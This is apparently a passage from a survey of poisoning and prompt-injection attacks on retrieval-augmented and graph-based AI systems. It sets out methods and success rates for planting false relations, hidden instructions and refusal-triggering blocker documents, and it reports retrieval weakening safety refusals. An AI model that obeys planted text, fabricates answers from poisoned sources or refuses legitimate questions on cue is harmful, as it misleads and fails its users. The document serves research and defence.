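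Each poisoned relation affected an average of 2.3 to 3.4 questions, but because the attack also plants supporting relations, it used only 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. In the best of these four cases, the attack used 68% as much text, a reduction of 32%, but the paper's introduction gives the reduction as 68%. The reduction also depends on the target questions having relations in common, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and they built their question sets with this in mind.

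GRAGPoison's success depended heavily on the supporting relations and on the claim that the false relation came later than the true one. Without that claim, the success rate fell by an average of 18.3 percentage points. One-document attacks on ordinary RAG use the same kind of claim, so some of GRAGPoison's effectiveness does not come from exploiting graphs.

An attacker who can edit existing documents may not need to add any. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that small changes to source text produced the attacker's chosen answers with a success rate above 93%. A second attack fragmented the graph by altering the wording that shows when two expressions refer to the same thing. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% after changes to less than 0.05% of the corpus. Editing existing documents requires more access than only adding new ones.

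### Results from 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, compared several attacks on ordinary RAG and three graph-based systems. Their own attack, also called KEPo, invents a dated series of events that leads from a true fact to the false one. This gives the extraction step a chain of relations that connects the false claim to entities already in the graph. The table shows average success rates over three question sets:

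| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

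Every attack succeeded less often on every graph-based system than on ordinary RAG. Global search was the hardest to poison, probably because it ranks whole communities and a little planted text rarely dominates a summary. GRAGPoison did noticeably worse than in its own paper, partly because two of the question sets were new. On MuSiQue, which both papers used, its success rate with local search was 80.2%, compared with 89.2% in the original. CorruptRAG, which also relies on a false update but was not designed for graphs, matched or beat GRAGPoison on average. This again suggests that making the update believable matters at least as much as designing the attack around shared relations.

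He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, compared a PoisonedRAG-style attack with an adaptation of GRAGPoison on the same index. The system answered 150 questions about British building standards, and each attack could plant five passages per question. The PoisonedRAG-style attack succeeded on 33 questions and the GRAGPoison adaptation on 22. Both rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if the correct value was missing from the answer.

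This result may not contradict Liang and colleagues, because He left out the claim that the false relation was more recent to isolate the effect of the graph. In the original attack, that claim had contributed more than any other feature of the story. The difference between 33 and 22 was also not significant under the study's corrected test. Among 60 questions whose attacked entity also appeared in another target, the graph attack succeeded on 9 and the text attack on 11, so these results neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from sharing entities across targets.

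In a separate trial, He planted fake amendments to three rules. All 18 answers gave the false value as current. None counted as a success because they also gave the genuine value, but a builder who followed them would have used the wrong measurement.

### Adding false triples to a stored graph

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that search Freebase, a large graph of general facts. Their attacker can read the graph and add triples but can't delete or change any. The added triples must use entities and relations already in the graph, which makes these triples harder to spot.

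For each question, GPT-4 proposes five plausible wrong answers, and another model predicts which relations a system would follow to find the answer. If the predicted path has relations r₁ to r_l, the attacker follows the first l − 1 of them to a genuine entity e and then adds

(e, r_l, â)

where â is one of the wrong answers. One test question asked which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. The true path leads from Bachelet to Chile and then to Spanish. The attack added triples that led from Chile to Italian and other languages.

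The researchers added at most 20 triples per question to graphs averaging about 4,200 triples. They used 1,628 questions from WebQSP and 3,531 harder ones from CWQ. Many questions have several correct answers, so the table below reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. Each cell gives the score before and after the attack.

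| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 / 38.1 | 54.9 / 36.5 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 / 50.2 | 49.7 / 41.8 |
| GCR | 71.1 / 63.9 | 52.3 / 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 / 46.3 | not tested |

Twenty random changes lowered RoG's WebQSP score only to 67.4, so the choice of triples mattered. But the false answers mostly appeared alongside the correct ones instead of replacing them. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of WebQSP questions, down from 85.9%. For the question about Bachelet, it answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. A false answer came first for 43% of RoG's questions in both sets, compared with 14% to 29% for the other systems.

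The attacker predicted the paths with the same model that RoG uses to plan its searches, so the false triples were probably exactly where RoG looked. This may explain why RoG suffered most. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the cause was RoG's reliance on a specialised model to write the answer, since GCR leaves the final choice to a general one. But when they gave RoG's search results to GPT-3.5, the F1 score still fell by 36%, whereas GCR, which also used GPT-3.5, lost only 10%.

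In RoG and SubgraphRAG, at least one planted triple reached the generator for more than 90% of the questions. Getting planted triples retrieved was therefore easy, but the generator rejected many of the false answers. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one.

The experiment didn't measure how many questions one false triple can affect, because each question had its own extract from Freebase. In a shared graph, a triple listing Italian as a language of Chile could affect other questions about Chile.

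### Is a graph safer than keyword search?

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared keyword search (BM25), an embedding retriever and a graph-based retriever. Compared with keyword search, the attack success rate was on average 14 percentage points lower with the graph-based retriever and 7 points lower with the embedding retriever. The advantage depended on the data, and questions from HotpotQA stayed vulnerable with all three retrievers.

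This result is compatible with the success of GRAGPoison and KEPo because the attacks and the graphs were different. Pereira and colleagues used a graph that linked related documents. Their planted passages opened with the question and repeated its main terms, which particularly suits keyword search. They didn't test false relations or claims written to survive extraction. Their findings agree with those of Liang and colleagues and the KEPo experiments that retrieval through a graph offers some protection against passages aimed at one question.

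Part of that protection came from the system declining to answer, which accounted for about 8 points of the 14-point fall. Additional correct answers accounted for only about 6 points. With embeddings, the system declined slightly less often than with keyword search and answered about 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

None of these comparisons shows that using a graph makes a system easier to poison overall. Attacks designed for graphs regain much of the success that other attacks lose during graph extraction, and poisoning a shared relation can spread the damage further. But in the KEPo experiments, even the strongest attack worked better on ordinary RAG.

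### False facts that outlast their source

In ordinary RAG, deleting a planted document and its passages from the index prevents the retriever from returning them. In an extracted graph, other stored text may still contain the false claim. If the shop deletes the notice about Corvin, Velmo's description and the community summary may still name Corvin as the maker. The language model wrote both from several documents, so the software can't simply cut out the sentence that came from the notice.

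He's experiments show that removing a document's passages from the prompt doesn't remove the information extracted from it into the graph. One defence kept out passages from documents that were not on an approved list, and lowered the success rate of the graph attack from 15.7% to 2.3%. In the remaining successes, the answers cited no planted passage. He examined the full prompt for two such questions, three times each, and each time found the false claim only in the entity or relation descriptions, not in the passages. The wording of a genuine amendment that was not on the list also reached the prompt through the descriptions, for 14 of 16 questions. He filtered passages when each question was asked and did not delete documents, so these results don't show how often a false fact survives deletion.

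The simplest remedy is to delete the document and rebuild the graph. Liang and colleagues rebuilt GraphRAG's index from scratch whenever they changed the corpus, but this takes a lot of compute because a language model must process the documents again. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes tracking which summaries and graph entries depend on each source. The system counts the sources behind each entry, so it can tell which entries came only from the deleted text and which have other support. It would still have to rewrite shared summaries, because lowering the count doesn't change their wording.

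*Lightfoot* (2026) describes a knowledge graph designed to support document deletion. It keeps the facts extracted from each passage separate and derives every other record from them. When somebody deletes a document, the system recalculates only the affected records, and the result is identical to a graph built without that document. By contrast, the agent memory system Zep marks old facts as superseded instead of removing them. If a planted update marked a true fact as superseded, an operator would have to delete the false fact and restore the true one.

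*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack on the auxiliary data, such as scores, used to guide the search through the graph. This data contains no facts, and systems may keep it in files without integrity checks, so an operator could find every triple correct and still get poor results. The attacker would need access to those files, which is much harder to get than the ability to add a document.

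## Retrieved documents that weaken a model's safety training

Most of the attacks described so far make an answer false or useless. Retrieved text can also change whether the generator agrees to answer. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but a model that refuses reliably on its own may refuse less often when it has documents to work from. Planted text can also make the model refuse an ordinary question.

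### Why refusals may not carry over

Safety training consists largely of showing a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the request usually stands alone. A RAG prompt also contains several passages and an instruction to answer from them. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, suspect that this difference weakens refusals. The model has a summarising task that its safety training did not cover, and relevant passages may make the subject seem acceptable. Once it starts to answer, it may add harmful details from its own knowledge. They did not examine the models' internal workings to test this explanation.

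Retrieved text could lead to a harmful answer in three ways:

- A document supplies the forbidden content, and the generator only has to repeat or summarise it.
- A document contains instructions to ignore the rules, and the generator obeys them. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and Phantom's passages worked this way when they made Llama 3 8B threaten users.
- A harmless document on the same subject makes the generator less likely to refuse, and the harmful content comes from the generator's own knowledge.

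In an early demonstration, *Pandora*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) supplied documents with forbidden content to GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT whose builder can upload files and write standing instructions. They built one GPT for each of four categories: adult content, harmful or abusive content, privacy violations and illegal activity. They asked ten prohibited questions per category, repeated each one, and read the answers themselves. The GPTs gave relevant, detailed answers 64.3% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% when the researchers put prohibited questions directly to ChatGPT.

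This shows that the files and instructions together worked, but not how much the files contributed. The researchers had written the standing instructions to favour answers based on the files, so the direct questions differed from the attack in more than one way.

### Harmless documents

An and colleagues tested retrieval with no attacker involved. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without retrieval. The corpus was English Wikipedia, divided into about 20 million paragraphs, and a keyword search supplied five paragraphs per question. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to label the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval.

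The researchers also used two language models to check whether the retrieved paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
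| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents did the most damage per question, but they turned up for only 5.3% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers was therefore

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

The model produced more than four-fifths of its unsafe answers when given documents that the judges considered safe. In some of these answers, it used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a passage about police tracking vehicles to give advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added material from its own knowledge, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents.

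A single document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found an effect from one document, and found that nearly tripling retrieval accuracy did not restore safety.

Gemma 7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, probably because it was bad at using the documents. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in them. Zephyr, another apparent exception, had little safety training to weaken.

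One weakness of An and colleagues' comparison is that the prompt's instructions changed along with the documents. Their judges could also have missed useful details in passages they labelled safe.

### Separating the answer from the subject

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more closely. They took harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles and gave five open models one of four things: no documents, a set that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, or random harmless documents. These are the shares of 346 questions that each model answered correctly, so a lower figure is better:

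| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A document containing the answer sharply raised the rate of harmful answers for every model. Documents that only shared the subject had much less effect. With these topic-related documents, separate safety judges found clearly more harmful answers from Qwen than with no documents, slightly more from Phi-4, and roughly the same number or fewer from the other three models. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so prompt length alone can't explain the harm.

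Some of that safety is shallow, however. When given random documents, models often declined because the documents did not contain the answer, without objecting to the request. Such a refusal would presumably disappear if someone added a document containing the answer.

The benchmark's questions may also understate the effect of harmless documents. Many depend on details from one article, which a model can't supply from memory even if it doesn't refuse. An and colleagues used more general questions, which gave the models more opportunity to answer from memory.

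### Warnings that increase harmful answers

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether a page's attitude to a harmful act affects how safely models answer. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, ranging from pages that opposed the act to pages that directly helped with it. GPT-4o scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

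| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on another subject | 1.72 |
| A page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| A page directly helping with the act | 2.91 |
| All relevant pages, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
| The same pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The same pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

The share of answers scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page. Even pages with warnings raised the average score. In one case, a page about responding to emergencies led Qwen 2.5 14B to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such answers were often not in the page. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject, the model refused again, which suggests the subject had prompted it to use its own knowledge.

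The order of requests also affected scores, which were lower when the model fetched the page for a harmless request and received a harmful request in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues think that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

Their results agree with RAG-Safety-Bench better than the averages suggest. Four of their eight models were from the Qwen 2.5 family, and opposing pages raised scores most for Qwen 2.5 14B, from 1.68 to 2.65, and Qwen 2.5 7B, from 1.97 to 2.90. Gemma 3 12B, which both teams tested, did not get worse with opposing pages, but neutral pages on the subject raised its score from 2.02 to 2.61. So the effect of harmless documents seems to depend on both the model and the kind of document.

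The effect was also smaller in most of the closed models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 point, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Measurements on newer models

In a later experiment, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, divided the process into two decisions. The user makes a harmful request and supplies the address of a page that helps with it. The model first chooses whether to fetch the page and then whether to answer. Multiplying the two rates gives the approximate share of all requests that end in a harmful answer after a fetch. These are the results for requests in English:

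| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 32.1% | 34.7% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.1% | 77.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | 29% |

Language made a large difference. When the request was in Igbo, Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page 77.4% of the time and answered harmfully in 79.9% of those cases, or about 62% of all Igbo requests. Newer models still give harmful answers with retrieval, but the experiment had no condition without a page, so it does not show that retrieval caused them.

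Two other studies found similar effects but cover more than document retrieval. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that access to tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of failed refusals from 13.6% to 18.1%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an agent's records of harmless past tasks can override its safety constraints, because the records encourage it to act.

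If refusals weaken because safety training leaves out retrieval, safety training that includes retrieval should help. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewards search agents for safety as well as usefulness. This method cut harmful output by more than 90% compared with agents trained only for usefulness. Some of that gain may come from avoiding the damage that training for usefulness does to safety. The tests covered only small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

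### Making a model refuse legitimate questions

An attacker can also exploit a model's caution to make it refuse users' questions. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) use the term "blocker document" for a planted text that stops a system from answering. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. A refusal is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it looks like normal behaviour and gives the user no claims to check.

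The attacker can query the system and edit one document of their own, but doesn't know which retriever or generator the system uses. One part of the document gets it retrieved and the other blocks the answer, much like PoisonedRAG's two parts. A program adjusts the blocking part based on the system's replies, aiming for a reply that claims a lack of information, a safety problem or a risk of misleading the user.

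Across six open models and two question sets, one document blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered, even though the other four retrieved passages were genuine. BadRAG, by comparison, used ten planted passages and a trigger to cause refusals.

The attack was much weaker on systems other than the one the attacker had built the document for. Blockers made for small models stopped at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers optimised directly against GPT-4o, they blocked one question, but they tried only ten. Rewording the user's question also reduced the success rate, to 16% or less.

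Shafran and colleagues argue that safer models are easier to block because the attack exploits their reluctance to answer. Llama 2 7B was the most vulnerable model and scored best overall on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark. But that comparison covered only three models, and rankings on other safety benchmarks did not match vulnerability. The idea is plausible for refusals on safety grounds, but it explains less about replies in which the model claims to lack information.

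Harmful text can cause refusals even when nobody designed it to. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful and harmless passages in varying proportions and asked harmless questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of them and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew. The prompt told both models to use only the passages, so some refusals may reflect missing information. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this sensitivity by planting text that looks like a forbidden request. The same text can trigger refusals for many questions, whereas Shafran and colleagues made a separate blocker for each one.

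### Innocent and complicit users

A sceptic could call much of this ordinary jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The objection fits *Pandora* well, because the person who built the custom assistant chose its files and instructions and already had much of the prohibited material, and anyone who used the assistant for the attack was asking for such material. It also applies to the two experiments by Nawal and colleagues if the user supplies both the harmful request and the page.

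It applies less well to An and colleagues' experiment. Their user asked for something harmful but didn't control the documents and needed no special technique, because ordinary retrieval weakened the refusals. An operator who tested the model only without documents would have underestimated the risk. Such a test can also overestimate the risk, since most of the jailbreak strings that An and colleagues optimised on Llama 3 8B without documents stopped working when they added documents.

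The case for a distinct risk is strongest when the user is innocent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish a user who sends hostile prompts from an outsider who controls content that the system may later retrieve. If an outsider plants the document, the user may be the victim, and their question contains no sign of an attack. Nawal and colleagues tested a safety filter that read each request together with the retrieved web page. The filter stopped 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when the same pages were paired with a neutral request for a summary.

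*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the training method of that name, describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT took from an unreliable GitHub page in its search results. The code exposed the developer's private key.

The researchers also tested 17 language models on 300 harmless questions, adding one unreliable website to the genuine search results for each question. In the worst case, GPT-4.1 mini produced the unsafe result 90.5% of the time. That figure covers misinformation, bias and advertising as well as harmful output and injected instructions, so it does not measure the failure of safety training alone. The researchers also kept only questions on which the attack had already worked against another agent.

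## Where corpus poisoning, backdoors and indirect prompt injection begin and end

The *SafeSearch* tests of unreliable websites counted false claims and injected instructions together. *RAGPoison* (2025), an account of an attack on RAG by the security company Snyk, also combines the terms in its subtitle, "Persistent Prompt Injection via Poisoned Vector Databases". *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) instead lists prompt injection and data poisoning as separate threats. The terms are hard to keep apart because they describe different features of an attack. "Corpus poisoning" refers to where the text is, "indirect prompt injection" to what the text does, and "backdoor" to when the behaviour appears.

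### Four questions

Four questions help to separate the terms:

- Does the text make a claim or give an order? Passage E, with its false 7-day deadline, makes a claim. A passage telling the generator to recommend a certain lamp gives an order.
- Does the effect depend on a trigger?
- Did the attacker change any model's weights?
- Is the text in a store, or does the system read it once? A stored passage can affect many users until somebody deletes it.

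| Term | Claim or order? | Trigger? | Weights changed? | Where is the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Either | Optional | No | In the retrieval corpus |
| Indirect prompt injection | Order | Optional | No | Anywhere the model reads |
| Data poisoning | Either | Optional | Yes, through training | In the training data |
| Backdoor | Either, or no text at all | Always | Often | Anywhere, or nowhere |

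One attack can fit several rows. An order planted in a corpus, for example, is both corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

To test whether a text gives the generator an order, we can suppose that everything in it is true and comes from a legitimate source, and then ask whether the generator would be right to follow it. If passage E were true, the generator would be right to give customers a 7-day deadline, so E works by abusing the trust in documents that RAG depends on. But if a supplier's leaflet contains an instruction for the assistant to recommend the supplier's lamps, the assistant should ignore the instruction even if every fact in the leaflet is correct. This test is better than going by grammar, because a returns policy may contain an instruction for staff to refuse late returns, and a generator that passes this on to a customer is working properly.

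By this test, the passages that BadRAG uses to cause refusals contain claims. They suggest that the retrieved material is private, and refusing would be reasonable if that were true.

### Hard cases

| Case | Claim or order? | Trigger? | Weights changed? | Stored? | Terms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact with no instruction | Claim | No | No | Yes | Corpus poisoning |
| A stored order retrieved for only one topic | Order | Perhaps | No | Yes | Corpus poisoning, indirect prompt injection, perhaps backdoor |
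| A backdoored retriever that returns a planted order | Order | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| A live web page with an order, read once | Order | No | No | No | Indirect prompt injection |
| A live web page with a false claim, read once | Claim | No | No | No | None |
| A true but one-sided document | Claim | Perhaps | No | Yes | Corpus poisoning, depending on the purpose |

A stored passage has no effect until a query retrieves it, so an instruction that appears for only one topic isn't necessarily a backdoor. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, describes a job applicant whose résumé contains hidden instructions for the model to recommend them. The system would retrieve that résumé mainly for questions about the applicant, as it would any other résumé. Phantom is closer to a backdoor because the attacker optimises its passage to appear whenever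 a query contains a chosen name, whatever else the query asks.

Clop and Teglia's attack, in which a backdoored retriever returns a document of instructions, counts as corpus poisoning, a backdoor and indirect prompt injection. To remove it fully, the operator has to delete the document and replace the retriever. If the operator only deletes the document, the retriever's altered weights remain, and the attack would work again once somebody replanted the document. Replacing only the retriever leaves the instructions in the corpus, and the new retriever might still return them for another query.

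A live web page is harder to classify. Suppose a user gives an assistant a link, and the assistant reads the page for one answer and keeps no copy. If the page contains instructions for the assistant, the attack is indirect prompt injection. If it contains only a false claim, none of the three terms fits, although the user may get the same wrong answer that a poisoned corpus would produce.

The classification can also depend on how the system found the page. Google's search index is a collection of pages, so a false page planted there to influence AI Overviews counts as corpus poisoning. The same page does not count if the system opens it from a user's link. An agent can move a text from one category to the other by saving it to memory, as in the attack that *MemoryDojo* examines.

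The four questions can't establish whether a true but one-sided document is part of an attack. BadRAG's attacker planted real news articles, but a campaign group might publish the same articles openly, hoping people will find them. Adding them to a corpus in order to change the answers is corpus poisoning. An operator can't identify that purpose from the text, and would have to check who added the articles and whether the corpus also contains other views.

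### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify the attacks

The NIST taxonomy lists PoisonedRAG and Phantom under indirect prompt injection, as examples of "knowledge base poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues reason that an attacker with "resource control" over what a model reads can affect how the system operates, because data and instructions share one channel. The attack comes from a third party, and the victim is often the user. PoisonedRAG fits this description well.

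PoisonedRAG fits the rest of the definition less well. In the taxonomy, resource control lets an attacker "inject system prompts" remotely, but PoisonedRAG's passages contain only a question and a false statement. Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it supplies false knowledge instead of instructions, and from data poisoning because it leaves the training data alone. NIST agrees on the second point. It classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, which its index lists separately from data poisoning.

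MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from a US non-profit research organisation, takes a different approach and describes the steps an attacker takes. Three of its techniques concern retrieval:

- MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing content that users' queries will retrieve and that will influence those users. The content can include a prompt injection or stand alone.
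- MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers getting malicious content into the data that a RAG system indexes. The content can be false or misleading information, a prompt injection or a false entry.
- MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* covers hiding a fake document inside a genuine entry, so that the generator mistakes part of one retrieved text for a separate search result.

One attack may therefore use two or three techniques. Planting passage E would involve both writing the content and poisoning the corpus. The definition of content crafting is also very broad, because it doesn't require the content to be false. Without its references to adversaries and abused trust, it would cover ordinary marketing.

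A false entry falls between a claim and an instruction. It doesn't have to tell the generator to do anything, but it misrepresents where the text came from, and the attacker may be able to fake the title, author and date. Like an injected instruction, it exploits the generator's difficulty in distinguishing the structure of the prompt from the contents of a document. MITRE notes that the fake document can escape monitoring tools and cannot be deleted directly. The corpus has no separate record of it, so an operator would have to find the genuine entry that contains it and edit or remove that entry.

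OWASP has the most categories. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks security risks, and the latest edition, released in August, is based on expert opinion and thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). It ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, written in partnership with OWASP, vector and embedding weaknesses can let attackers poison retrieval results. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that the scope of this category has not changed since 2025.

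The 2025 descriptions overlap considerably. The category for vectors and embeddings has its own entry for "data poisoning", and its example is the résumé with hidden instructions. This is poisoning in that somebody has put a malicious document in the corpus, but no model is trained on it and the harm comes from the instructions, so the example would fit equally well under prompt injection.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* says that poisoning can affect pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, and describes embedding as converting text into vectors. A RAG system embeds every passage in its corpus, so the category, read literally, also covers planted passages. The same page lists prompt injection as one way to bias a model's outputs or insert misleading data. The hidden instruction in the résumé could therefore go in any of the three categories.

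A second OWASP project, the AI Exchange, classifies threats mainly by when they occur. It separates threats that arrive through a model's input, threats during development, and conventional security threats at runtime. *Runtime conventional security threats* includes "attacks on augmentation data" in the runtime group, whereas prompt injection is an input threat. But the guide for security reviewers in *AI Security Overview* lists retrieval indexes beside system prompts and fine-tuning data, and refers readers to OWASP's advice on prompt injection and development practices.

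### Comparing an order with a false claim

Zou and colleagues' experiments give some idea of whether the difference between claims and orders matters in practice. For comparison with PoisonedRAG, they planted texts that named the target question and told the generator to give the attacker's answer. They used the same set-up as in their main tests, with PaLM 2 as the generator. In each cell below, the first figure is the average share of the top five results that were planted texts, and the second is the ASR.

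| Question set | Order | False content alone | PoisonedRAG, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73% / 62% | 48% / 69% | 96% / 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99% / 93% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 75% / 71% | 36% / 57% | 89% / 91% |

On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) was 35 percentage points higher than the order's, but its passages also took many more of the top-five places. On HotpotQA, where both kinds of text filled almost every place, the difference was only six questions out of 100. So much of the gap on Natural Questions probably comes from retrieval rather than from how the text affected the generator.

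The results for false content alone suggest that PaLM 2 was somewhat more likely to accept a claim than to obey an order. On Natural Questions, the false content took fewer places than the orders but succeeded more often. On HotpotQA, it took the same share of places as the orders and succeeded on all the targets. The MS-MARCO result is harder to interpret because the false content took less than half as many places as the orders.

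These tests used one fixed form of planted instruction, which the researchers did not optimise for the generator, and newer models may respond differently. Vassilev and colleagues list training methods that teach models to give some parts of a prompt more authority than others. A model trained this way might follow fewer planted instructions but still accept false claims, which would widen the gap.

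For an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, the choice between a false claim and an instruction may matter little once the text reaches the generator. It matters more for avoiding detection. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught most prompt injections with few false alarms, but a plain false statement contains no instruction for such detectors to find.

Injected orders can also cause more kinds of harm. The NIST taxonomy includes orders that make a model waste time on background tasks, forward private emails to an attacker, or send copies of the malicious message to all of a user's contacts. A false claim in a question-answering system can't easily do these things. The distinction is less clear for agents, since AgentPoison's planted records led agents to take harmful actions by giving them bad examples to imitate, without any direct order.

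Attackers can combine the two as well, as DisarmRAG does by planting false passages together with an order not to check them.

### One broad category or several?

The best argument for one broad category is that some defences work whatever the planted text contains. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs can go. NIST suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. If the shop's assistant cannot issue refunds, a planted text can't make it issue one, whether the text orders the refund or falsely claims that the manager has approved it.

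A broad category also avoids gaps between narrow ones. If one team were responsible only for the corpus and another only for injected instructions, neither would be responsible for a false claim on a live web page that the system reads once. The category "outside text that an attacker controls" covers this case.

The argument for separate categories is that many other defences work against only one kind of attack. Most of the specific measures NIST lists for indirect prompt injection deal with instructions. Operators can filter instructions out of outside data, mark untrusted text, or tell the model to ignore instructions in that text. None of these would stop the shop's assistant from using passage E, because the assistant is supposed to take facts from retrieved passages and E doesn't ask it to do anything else. An operator who relied on this list could wrongly conclude that the corpus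 was safe.

Restricting permissions wouldn't help much with E either, because the harm is the answer itself. A customer who believes the 7-day deadline may give up a refund. OWASP's advice on vectors and embeddings is more useful here. OWASP recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, auditing the knowledge base regularly and logging what the system retrieves. But an operator can't fully verify the sources of a system that reads arbitrary web pages, so this advice suits a closed corpus better.

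Defending against changed weights requires different measures again. OWASP recommends tracking where training data came from, checking data suppliers and monitoring training for signs of data and model poisoning. Auditing the corpus would not find a backdoor that uses only genuine documents, such as the one Xu, Hua and Xiao built.

A defence against one attack can increase exposure to another. OWASP's advice on data and model poisoning includes storing information from users in a vector database, so that operators can change it without retraining the model. It also recommends RAG to reduce false answers. Storing users' text in the database keeps it out of the model's weights, but puts it in a corpus where the retriever may find it. An operator who treated both problems as "poisoning" could easily miss the new risk.

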